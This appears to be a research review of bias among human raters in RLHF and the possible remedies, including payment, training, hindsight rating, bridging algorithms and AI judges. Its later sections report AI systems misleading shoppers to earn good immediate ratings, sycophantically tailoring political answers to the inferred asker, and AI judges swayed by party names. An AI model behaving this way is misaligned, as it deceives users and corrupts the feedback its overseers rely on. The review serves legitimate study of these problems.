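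None of these experiments used AI answers. The closest evidence comes from Recchia and colleagues, who found that people deferred less to GPT-3.5's guess after reading an argument for each answer. Debate also has the judge consider the opposite case, but an opponent supplies it, so the judge does not have to imagine it.

### Paying people to be right

Paying people for correct answers is meant to discourage partisan cheering, which is giving the answer that flatters one's party while knowing or suspecting that it is wrong. People lose nothing by cheering in an ordinary survey, but they earn less if correct answers are paid.

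In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber (2015) found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by roughly 60%. For instance, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan, although it fell. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by roughly 80%. Apparently, some people had been guessing in their party's favour and would admit they didn't know if they were paid to.

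*You Cannot Be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) found that payment also reduced partisan differences in how Americans described the economy, as did a free on-screen appeal to answer accurately. This is consistent with the failure of the instruction to be fair, because an appeal can stop people from saying what they do not believe, but the students who read the death-penalty studies probably believed their own ratings.

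The 60–80% of partisan disagreement that payment removed may not all be cheering, because payment can also make people think harder or give the answer they expect the researchers to count as correct. The figure also depends on the task. In *Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)information* (2023), Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues paid Americans to judge whether political headlines were true, in four experiments with 3,364 people. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines that suited the other party. Payment may reveal less hidden knowledge in this task, because many people know roughly how the economy is doing but few can know whether an unfamiliar headline is true.

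Rathje and colleagues also paid some people to identify headlines that their political allies would like, and this made their judgments of truth less accurate. Developers could cause a similar problem by rewarding raters for agreeing with other raters. If most raters lean one way, a rater can earn more by predicting the group's opinion than by checking the claim.

Developers can pay raters for accuracy only when they already know the correct answer. They can mix test questions into ordinary work and pay according to the results, but raters may learn to recognise the tests. Questions of values, such as whether school closures were worth the harm to children, have no known correct answer to reward. Even with a bonus for correct answers, the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in its mistakes.

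### What remains when the source is hidden

Hiding names prevents people from judging a text by who wrote it, which the Austrian coders did when they saw the Greens' name on a statement. But readers can often tell which side a text is on without a name. Stray and colleagues hid the models' names, but participants still disagreed about one-sided answers.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi both hid outlet names and logos and paid participants for correct judgments. In a laboratory at LUISS, a university in Rome, 76 people each judged 30 short news items about immigration, the economy, foreign policy and LGBT rights as true or false. A computer picked one of each participant's judgments from each of three phases, and the participant received €5 for each one that was correct.

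Seven of the ten items in each phase were true. People wrote the false items in the first phase, and a GPT-4 model wrote those in the second and third. In the third phase, participants also saw an AI's rating of the probability that each item was true, between 5% and 95%. They did not know that the ratings came from Grok or how accurate they were.

Participants were right 82%, 84% and 80% of the time in the three phases, and the differences were not statistically significant. They were more likely to accept false news that suited their views and to reject true news that did not. For someone whose position on immigration is halfway between the centre of the scale and one end, Manghi's regression predicts an error rate in the first phase about 6 percentage points higher when the wrong answer suited their politics than when the right answer did. In the third phase, with the AI's ratings on screen,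 the difference would be about 15 points.

A correct answer could earn €5, so people had little reason to answer just to support their side, and most of these errors probably reflect what they believed. The experiment cannot show whether those beliefs came from wishful thinking or from ordinary prior knowledge. It also cannot show how much paying people and hiding sources helped, because everyone was paid and nobody saw a source.

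The apparent harm from the AI's ratings is less certain. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.022) and remained after controlling for topic and whether items were true. But everyone went through the phases in the same order, and each phase had its own pool of only 16 items. In the second phase, which had no ratings either, politics hardly predicted errors. Such swings might come from the particular items. The p-value accounts for differences between participants, but not for the chance that another 16 items would give a different result. A better experiment would randomly show or hide the rating for the same item.

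Still, the ratings did not make people more accurate. Errors did not fall reliably as the AI's probability for the correct answer rose. Participants also rejected more true items than in the previous phase (12.3% of all decisions, up from 8.3%), though the increase was of borderline statistical significance. They may have become warier of the news in general. A developer who gives raters an AI fact-checker should therefore test whether it improves their labels rather than rely on the checker's own accuracy.

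### Training that lasts

Training can reduce a bias that people do not know they have. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game or watch a video about common biases. The game gave players practice and personal feedback, while the video only explained the biases. One experiment covered the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character rather than their situation, the belief that one is less biased than others, and confirmation bias.

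The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% at both points. These are large effects for a single session, but the researchers measured them with tests of the same biases they had just taught. Raters would have to recognise the bias for themselves while doing other work.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) gives some evidence that playing a debiasing game can reduce confirmation bias in later decisions. The study followed 290 graduate students who worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it tested for bias. Students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. However, the course schedule determined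 which students trained before the case. The case also did not involve party politics, and confirmation bias may be harder to reduce when a person's group identity is involved.

In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities for future political events and later find out what happened. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11% in each of four years of tournaments, and that practice also helped. An 11% improvement would lower a score of 0.25 to about 0.22.

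Forecasters learn the outcome of each question, which most raters never do. Even feedback does not guarantee improvement, as Moore and Healy's quizzes showed. A developer could train raters on questions with known answers and check a few months later whether the benefit had lasted. It would be especially useful to know whether training makes conservative and liberal raters agree more about facts, because general tests of bias do not measure this.

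### Answering before the AI does

People who see an AI's suggestion first may never form a view of their own. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to make people think before accepting a suggestion. People had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer to appear, or ask to see it. The 199 participants chose ingredients that would make meals healthier, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

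These designs reduced overreliance (accepting wrong suggestions) compared with ordinary AI suggestions and explanations. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The main result pools the three designs, so it does not show how much answering first would help on its own.

Experiments on AI answers suggest that having people answer first is not enough. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers and the judges of Covid-19 claims all gave their own answers first, and the AI still misled many of them. Neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's answer first, so it is unclear whether answering first reduced deference. It may help most when people know enough about a topic to have a view worth defending, as many do about food.

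Committing first could make a partisan rater more biased. Little and Nunnari found that people read information with more bias when they already had a side to argue for. A rater who has just declared that closures failed might read the AI's answer as something to rebut. Asking for a probability, without a written defence, may reduce that risk, and it gives the developer a record of how far the AI's answer changed the rater's view.

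### Correcting beliefs about the AI's abilities

Raters may also misjudge what the AI they are training can do. For example, a self-driving car might have to choose between a short road along a cliff and a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car will become a perfect driver may prefer the cliff road. If the car still drives badly after training, that preference could lead it to take the cliff road and go over the edge.

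*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect people's labels. One group first watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely. Another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

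People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the control group. The analysis included 138 of the 259 people recruited, 46 in each group, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. If the videos changed how confident people felt, keeping only those answers could have created part of the difference.

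This shows that beliefs about an AI can change labels, but not that correcting the beliefs makes the labels better. For that, Dandekar and colleagues relied on theory and simulated raters. They define the ideal belief as the one whose labels produce the best policy the training can achieve. In a simplified setting, if a rater's estimate of the value of an action is off by δ, then:

value of trained policy ≥ best achievable value − δ / (1 − γ)

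Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, an error of one point could lead to a loss of up to ten points. This worst case assumes that raters never choose at random and that training follows every label.

In the simulation, which used a small grid with a goal and two cliffs, accurate beliefs about the agent did not always help, even though the simulated raters followed the theory exactly. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from a rater who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a rater who thought it never moved at random. When it moved at random 10% of the time, labels from the rater with the correct belief produced the lower return (1.5 against 3.1).

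Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the AI's known limitations, or showing them its latest version at intervals during training. Chatbot developers could, for instance, tell raters that the model invents sources. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings about political bias made people resist accurate arguments as well. A warning would probably have to describe specific errors to avoid causing general distrust.

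### Changing the question

Errors may also arise because raters understand the question differently from how the training algorithm treats their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the formula that developers use to interpret them. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a game. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination.

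Raters can compare two paths by partial return, which is the points earned so far, or by regret, which is how far the moves fall short of the best possible play. Suppose one path picks up a coin and another heads straight for the destination without reaching it. A rater judging by partial return prefers the first, while one judging by regret prefers the second. If the algorithm assumes a different standard from the one raters use, it will draw the wrong conclusions even when they label sincerely and carefully.

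In one experiment, researchers taught ten people to calculate partial return and ten to calculate regret, with examples, practice and feedback. Each group's choices fitted the standard it was taught better than the choices of ten untrained people did. The regret training did not carry over to a new game with different rules, perhaps because the extra learning tired people out. People also took about twice as long when they had to learn a standard.

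Better-fitting labels did not always produce a better AI. People trained in partial return gave labels that fitted that standard, but the AI trained on those labels performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to a technical problem in recovering rewards from such labels.

Another experiment changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, another wording moved choices significantly towards a standard it was not meant to promote. These results are fragile because each group had only nine or ten people, particularly as the tests compared hundreds of individual labels, many of them from the same person.

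The two standards differ mainly when an AI takes a series of actions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference largely disappears when raters compare single answers, as they do in most chatbot training. For chatbots, the more useful lesson is that the wording of a question can change raters' labels without changing what they want, and not always in the intended direction. This supports Coyne's advice to ask about accuracy and political values separately, but developers would need to test the new questions before relying on them.

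Survey researchers have long treated wording this way. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) applies their perspective to RLHF, describing it as both a survey and a form of content moderation. On this view, a label records a person's response to a particular question on a particular screen. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise want developers to establish that responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. The stated purpose of the survey can also affect responses. Treiman, Ho and Kool, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that when people think their answers will train an AI, they sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the norms they want it to have.

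D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards. They concluded that the company discloses too little for outsiders to assess whose values its systems reflect. Their study does not show which survey methods would reduce bias. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all of the model's human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to be able to trace a model's leanings to the wording of a question.

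### Judging after the outcome is known

Raters often have to guess whether an answer will be useful, and the answer can influence their guess. If a shopping chatbot falsely says a television has 8K resolution, a customer who wants 8K will be pleased with the answer until the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the customer's needs, before they rate the conversation.

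The simulation must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so that the chatbot gains nothing by creating false expectations. The simulator's errors about the world do not by themselves restore that incentive, but they can still end up in the labels.

The researchers tested the idea with 200 people, randomly assigning each to one of two versions of a small Llama model. One version had been trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Each participant had a requirement for a product, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

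| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

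The later ratings, unlike the immediate ones, distinguished a chatbot that misled people from one that helped them. This is good evidence that waiting for outcomes improves people's evaluations of a finished model. The evidence about training is less direct, because the training labels came from another AI, Llama 3.1, rather than from human raters.

The benefit partly extended beyond shopping. The original model scored 0.685 on one sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, and training on later ratings lowered it to 0.667. These changes are small, but they suggest that a chatbot can learn a general habit of pleasing people from feedback on sales conversations.

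Asking raters to judge in hindsight works best when a clear outcome arrives soon. A buyer can check a television's resolution once it is delivered, but raters have no similarly quick way to check whether school closures slowed a virus. A developer could show them a simulated expert review instead, but if the simulation contained the same mistake the raters had made, it would only make them more confident in it.

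### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Bias or error | Setting of the evidence | Effect | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Favouring congenial evidence | Students rating death-penalty studies | Little bias remained | Ask for few alternatives |
| Payment for accuracy | Partisan cheering | Survey questions; headlines | Party gap down 60–80%; bias down 30% | Needs a known correct answer |
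| Hiding names | Judging by source | Austrian party statements | Removed a 22-point effect of the Greens' name | Text may still reveal its side |
| AI truth ratings | Errors that follow politics | Paid news judgments (Manghi) | No gain in accuracy; bias may have grown | Items differed between phases |
| Bias training | Confirmation bias and others | Tests of bias; a business case | At least 19–32% less bias at first | Lasted two months or more |
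| Forecasting training | Inaccurate probabilities | Political forecasts | Brier scores 6–11% better | Outcomes become known |
| Answering before the AI, waiting or asking for its answer | Automation bias | Choosing ingredients with an AI | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted | Pooled result for three designs |
| Informing raters about the AI | Wrong beliefs about its abilities | Driving clips (Dandekar and colleagues) | Videos changed labels slightly | Better human labels not shown |
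| Teaching a standard | Mismatch with the training formula | Simple games (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Labels fitted better | One of two standards carried over to a new game |
| Rating after outcomes | False expectations | Shopping chatbot (Liang and colleagues) | Regret 23% instead of 64% | Outcome must be observable or simulated |

No experiment in the table tests whether a remedy makes partisan raters' labels of AI answers more accurate. The best evidence for remedies against partisan error comes from surveys and from studies of headlines and the death penalty. The experiments aimed at improving AI training used driving, games and shopping, where raters had no party to defend. Most of the remedies help people use or report what they already know, but a rater who is sincerely wrong about school closures needs new information, which rating after outcomes provides.

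## Can bias be corrected after labelling, or avoided by using AI judges?

Developers can correct some bias after labelling, but only with information the labels do not contain, such as known answers to some of the questions. AI judges have matched or beaten people at assessing disputed claims about Covid-19, but they have their own biases, including a stronger reaction to party names than human coders showed.

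### What choices cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that nobody can work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how the person errs. They describe a person with a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person turns wants into actions, biases included. Together these produce the person's behaviour, π:

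p(R) = π

An observer sees only a rater's choices. Suppose a rater always picks the answer that says school closures achieved nothing. She may value such answers and choose what she values. In principle, she could also hate them and reliably choose what she hates, or have no preference and click out of habit. All three explanations fit every choice she will ever make, so collecting more labels cannot show which is correct.

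Scientists usually deal with silly explanations by preferring simple ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work here. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little extra code, so the account in which she wants the opposite of what she chooses is about as simple as the sensible one. An account in which she wants exactly what she does is probably simpler than a realistic one, which has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. (This last step is an informal argument, not a proof.)

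Their proof concerns systems that infer a person's goals by watching them, and it assumes the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly. An RLHF developer knows much less, so the limit applies at least as strongly. The biased choice formula, σ(d + b), has the same problem on a small scale, because choices reveal only the sum of quality and bias.

People recognise each other's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others plausibly want and what counts as sensible, which they could not have got from observation alone. A developer who wants to correct labels needs such an assumption too. For factual questions, one is fairly easy to defend if experts have checked some of the answers. The developer can measure the raters' bias on those answers, assuming that the experts are right and that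 the raters make similar mistakes elsewhere. The developer can't do this for questions of value, because there are no verified answers to compare the labels with.

### Balancing the pool

The simplest correction is to recruit equal numbers of raters from each side, or to weight their labels to achieve the same balance. This assumes that the two sides' opposing mistakes roughly cancel out. In a large balanced pool, the majority is right when the two sides' rates of correct votes add up to more than 100%. If 85% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans judge a claim correctly, 57.5% of the pool is right. If only 10% of Republicans do, that share falls to 47.5% and the majority is wrong.

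Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested balanced pools of raters on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening lines, and half also saw the publisher's web domain. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

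When participants saw the publisher, the average rating of eight people correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62, which was not statistically different. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation among fact-checkers.

The crowd of 22 still did slightly worse than a professional would have. It was compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than any one of them and so easier to match. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other would correlate with that average at about 0.72, slightly higher than the crowd did. But the crowd cost far less, and its members had read only a few lines.

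The crowd was least reliable on the articles that professional fact-checkers also found difficult. Given one true article and one that was not, a crowd of 26 people who could see the publishers rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The fact-checkers were unanimous on only about half of the articles. For those, the figure was 90–92% with large crowds, and for the rest it was 74–78%.

The crowd agreed slightly more with the fact-checkers when it could see the publisher. This is one reason not to hide sources from raters, because a source can be evidence as well as a partisan cue.

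Allen and colleagues also found that people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more. Those people may have been more accurate, or the fact-checkers may have shared their leanings. A developer who trusts the fact-checkers has a reason to recruit more Democrats, while one who suspects them of bias has a reason to keep the pool balanced. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which developer is right, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to the fact-checkers as well as the raters.

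A pool of labellers balanced by party can still lean one way on an issue that cuts across party lines, such as the death penalty. And even when biases cancel out in the vote, they make the reward model underestimate how much better the true answer is.

### Rewarding agreement across the divide

Bridging gives a high score to items that people with opposing views both like. The best-known example is the algorithm that decides which notes appear under posts in Community Notes, the successor to Birdwatch on X. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, which predicts each rating from this formula:

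rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user · f_note

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_user is how lenient the user is. f_user and f_note represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. i_note is the note's remaining helpfulness after the other terms are accounted for. The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings, without data on anyone's party.

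Community Notes uses the viewpoint term to account for partisan ratings, whereas an ordinary recommender system would use it to show people what they already agree with. Community Notes then ranks notes by i_note. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, a note that splits the two sides gets a large f_note and a small i_note, while a note that both sides like gets the reverse.

For a simplified example, suppose that μ is 0.4, that users are equally lenient and that their viewpoints are either +1 or −1.

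| Note | Helpful, users at +1 | Helpful, users at −1 | i_note | f_note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by both sides | 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Liked by one side | 95% | 15% | 0.15 | 0.40 |

If 90 of the 100 people who rate the second note are at +1, then 87% of its ratings will be "helpful". That would have met the 84% threshold for recommending a note under an early Birdwatch rule. The score i_note stays at 0.15 because it reflects how a user halfway between the sides would respond, regardless of how many people from each side voted. Bridging can therefore correct for a lopsided pool of raters, provided that some people from the smaller side take part.

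The formula does not measure whether a note is true. Suppose the second note accurately says that school closures slowed the virus, and X publishes only notes with an i_note of at least 0.4. Even if every user on one side found the note helpful, X would not publish it unless at least 60% of the other side found it helpful too. X would, however, publish a false note that appealed to both sides. Bridging rests on the assumption that people who usually disagree will like the same note mainly because it is accurate and fair, which fails on questions where one side rejects a fact.

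X has since added other filters. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), one of them blocks any note whose f_note is 0.5 or more in either direction, which makes it even harder for true but divisive notes to appear. X also represents each viewpoint with a single number, which may not capture a dispute that divides parents from everyone else rather than left from right.

There is good evidence that the published notes are useful. In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues randomly assigned people to see notes or not. The notes the algorithm selected made people less likely to agree with misleading claims, and people of different political affiliations found them helpful. On Twitter, people who saw such notes on a post were less likely to share it. The researchers worked for Twitter and were testing their employer's product. The results also provide little information about the downside of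 bridging, which depends on how many accurate notes never appeared. Other companies have adopted the approach anyway. *Trust the crowd* lists a YouTube pilot in 2024, followed in 2025 by TikTok and by Meta's announcement that Community Notes would replace its expert fact-checkers.

A developer could score chatbot answers the same way and use the answer's equivalent of i_note as the reward. This would require several ratings per answer and many per rater, because a single rating cannot separate an answer's quality from its politics. The Birdwatch data contained about ten ratings per note and 21 per rater. On questions of values, the results would resemble Stray and colleagues' balanced answers. On questions of fact, the chatbot might learn to give a vague, inoffensive answer when the true one would offend half its users.

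### Discounting suspect labels

Developers can also try to identify the biased labels and give them less weight. This is gentler than dropping inconsistent raters, which can remove a point of view along with the noise. Horter and colleagues do it by letting β, the rationality parameter in the choice formula, vary from one label to the next:

β = σ(k(θ − D))

D is the estimated chance that bias influenced the rater's choice. θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β changes around that point. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with a D of 0.8 gets a β of 0.05, and one with a D of 0.2 gets 0.95. An AI estimates D from the question and the answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a mistake that most people make keeps nearly full weight.

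If a developer distrusts all the raters, lowering β for everyone will increase the effect of their bias. Suppose three in four raters choose a biased answer over a correct one. The fitted scores must then satisfy σ(β × gap) = 0.75, where the gap is the biased answer's lead, so the gap is 1.10/β. The biased answer leads by 1.1 points at β = 1 and by 11 points at β = 0.1. The lead grows because a lower β assumes that the raters are more careless, and if careless raters still agree three to one, the difference between the answers must be very large.

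The result depends on the β of the suspect labels relative to that of the trusted ones. For a single pair of answers, the one whose supporters have the larger total β gets the higher score. If three biased choices have a β of 0.05 each and the one correct choice has a β of 0.95, the totals are 0.15 and 0.95, and the correct answer scores about two and a half points higher. If the AI had mistaken the biased choices for correct ones and the correct choice for a biased one, the biased answer would have won by more than the three-to-one vote justified.

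Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, which is relying too much on the first piece of information. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting biased one. The researchers simulated biased labels, without human raters, by marking the biased answer as preferred, usually three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a small language model. The table shows how often the language model answered correctly on the larger of their two datasets. Before this training, it answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

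| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, training with a fixed β nearly eliminated correct answers. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better, as expected from the arithmetic, but varying β prevented this. Varying β also beat every fixed value on a smaller dataset with only 21 test questions, but its 8.3-point gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

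The first row of the table suggests that the improvement came from the judgments of the AI that estimated D. The labels in that row favour each answer equally often, so they contain no information about which one is correct, yet the model trained with a varying β was right 82.7% of the time. That is close to the 82.2% of the time that the AI could identify the more biased of two answers. The simulated human labels contributed nothing in this row and did harm in the others. Real raters would presumably know some things that the AI did not, and the experiment could not measure how much of that knowledge the method would preserve.

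The results for individual biases fit this reading. Accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed-β model for the 21 biases that the AI detected more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four on which the AI was close to guessing. For each bias, the researchers also used 20 questions with known answers to find where the AI was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts there. The method therefore relies on these known answers and on trust in the AI as its outside assumptions.

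The experiments did not cover partisan bias, where both parts of that assumption are harder to defend. An AI that leaned left might find bias more often in conservatives' labels, and the correction would then add a political slant to the reward model. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI overrule people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic. They consider overruling justified where decades of experiments have shown that people choose badly, but no experiment could show that someone is wrong to oppose abortion. If a label is a vote on values, as in Coyne's authority model, discounting it takes away part of the labeller's vote.

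*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match the rater's true preferences. In a setting where people tend to judge unreliably, the adjusted reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. Horter and colleagues describe this approach as estimating reliability from the difficulty of the task, using signals such as the time a rater spent. They object that it discounts everyone who faced a hard question, including those who got it right. If all the labels on a question get the same low reliability estimate (β), the majority's choice still wins. The adjustment can then help only indirectly, by letting easier questions determine how much the reward model values accuracy compared with, say, length.

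Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for signs of strain in the raters. Their audit framework sets out five predictions that would hold if stressful work shifted people's preferences, for example towards answers that offer strong emotional validation early on. Their proposed correction assumes that a rested rater's judgment is closer to the truth than a strained one's. The plan would be difficult to test properly because public datasets rarely record a rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks, though developers could easily start keeping such records.

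### Replacing people with AI judges

If an AI can tell which labels are biased, it could also give the verdicts itself. Rahman and colleagues tried this with their debates about Covid-19. Some of the AI judges were plain models, while others received a persona based on one of the human judges, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about vaccines and masks.

| Judge | Right after a debate |
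|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

Plain AI judges did about as well as people, at much lower cost. Surprisingly, GPT-4o was more accurate when it imitated people, half of whom were sceptics, than when it judged without a persona. Nothing in the experiment explains this. The personas may have made GPT-4o read the arguments more critically, or any extra detail in the prompt might have had the same effect. Giving some judges an equally long but irrelevant persona, such as a list of hobbies, would help distinguish these possibilities.

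GPT-4o agreed with the human judges' verdicts 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without, so the personas did not make it judge debates more like the people it was imitating. Given their accuracy, a persona judge and a human judge would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The AI judges therefore could not reliably substitute for particular sceptics or believers, even though they were right more often than the humans.

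The test also somewhat favoured GPT-4o, because copies of it were the debaters and it had helped to select the claims. The claims came from published research, some of which GPT-4o may have seen in training. A developer who needs a judge for a new question cannot count on the model having seen relevant research, though a current model would probably know more of the facts than GPT-4o did.

Using an AI judge means assuming that it makes fewer mistakes than human raters, or at least different ones. The second assumption is doubtful, because models learn from human writing and often from human feedback.

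### Party names and the person asking

Political cues can affect AI judges more strongly than they affect people. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the Austrian experiment on party names with two models from OpenAI and two from Meta. They gave each model the same 200 statements about immigration, presenting every statement with each of the four parties' names and with no party name.

The Greens' name made human coders 22 percentage points more likely to code a statement as positive. It made the AIs 46 points more likely to do so in the statistical model closest to the one used for the human coders. The size of the AI effect is uncertain, because the estimate was only 14 points in a simpler model that ignored differences between statements, but its direction is clear. The AIs also responded to the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties, which had no detectable effect on people.

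Repeating the question did not remove the effect. Meta's models gave almost identical labels in all ten runs, and the least consistent of the four models still gave mostly the same labels each time. A developer who checked only for consistency would have rated these annotators highly.

Models adjust their political answers to the user, which could also make them unreliable judges. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, survey questions. On the 500 questions that most divided the parties, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the asker was presented as a progressive Democrat.

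The shift to the right was much larger than the shift to the left. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models treat the asker as left-leaning by default. When given no identity and asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time. The models may be adapting their answers to such an asker. But as with Fu and colleagues' prompts, they may also have treated the asker's description as a request to tailor the answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably played a part, but doubt it explains everything.

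These were opinion questions, whereas an AI judge often has to decide whether a claim is true. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that factual verdicts may be less easily swayed, since GPT-4o became more accurate even though half its personas were sceptical. But nobody in either study tested whether an AI's verdict on the same factual answer changes with the user's politics. Until someone does, developers have good reason to remove signs of the user's politics, and the names of parties and companies, from an AI judge's prompt. That will not always be possible, because the conversation being judged may reveal the user's views.

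AI judges have a practical advantage over people because a developer can show an AI the same answer under every party's name and for every kind of user, without it remembering its previous verdict. If the verdict changes, the developer has found a bias and can average over the versions or send the case to a person. This test detects only reactions to cues, so it would miss a false claim about school closures that the judge learned in training. The judge would give the same wrong verdict every time, and to find the error, the developer would again need an answer they had independent reason to trust.
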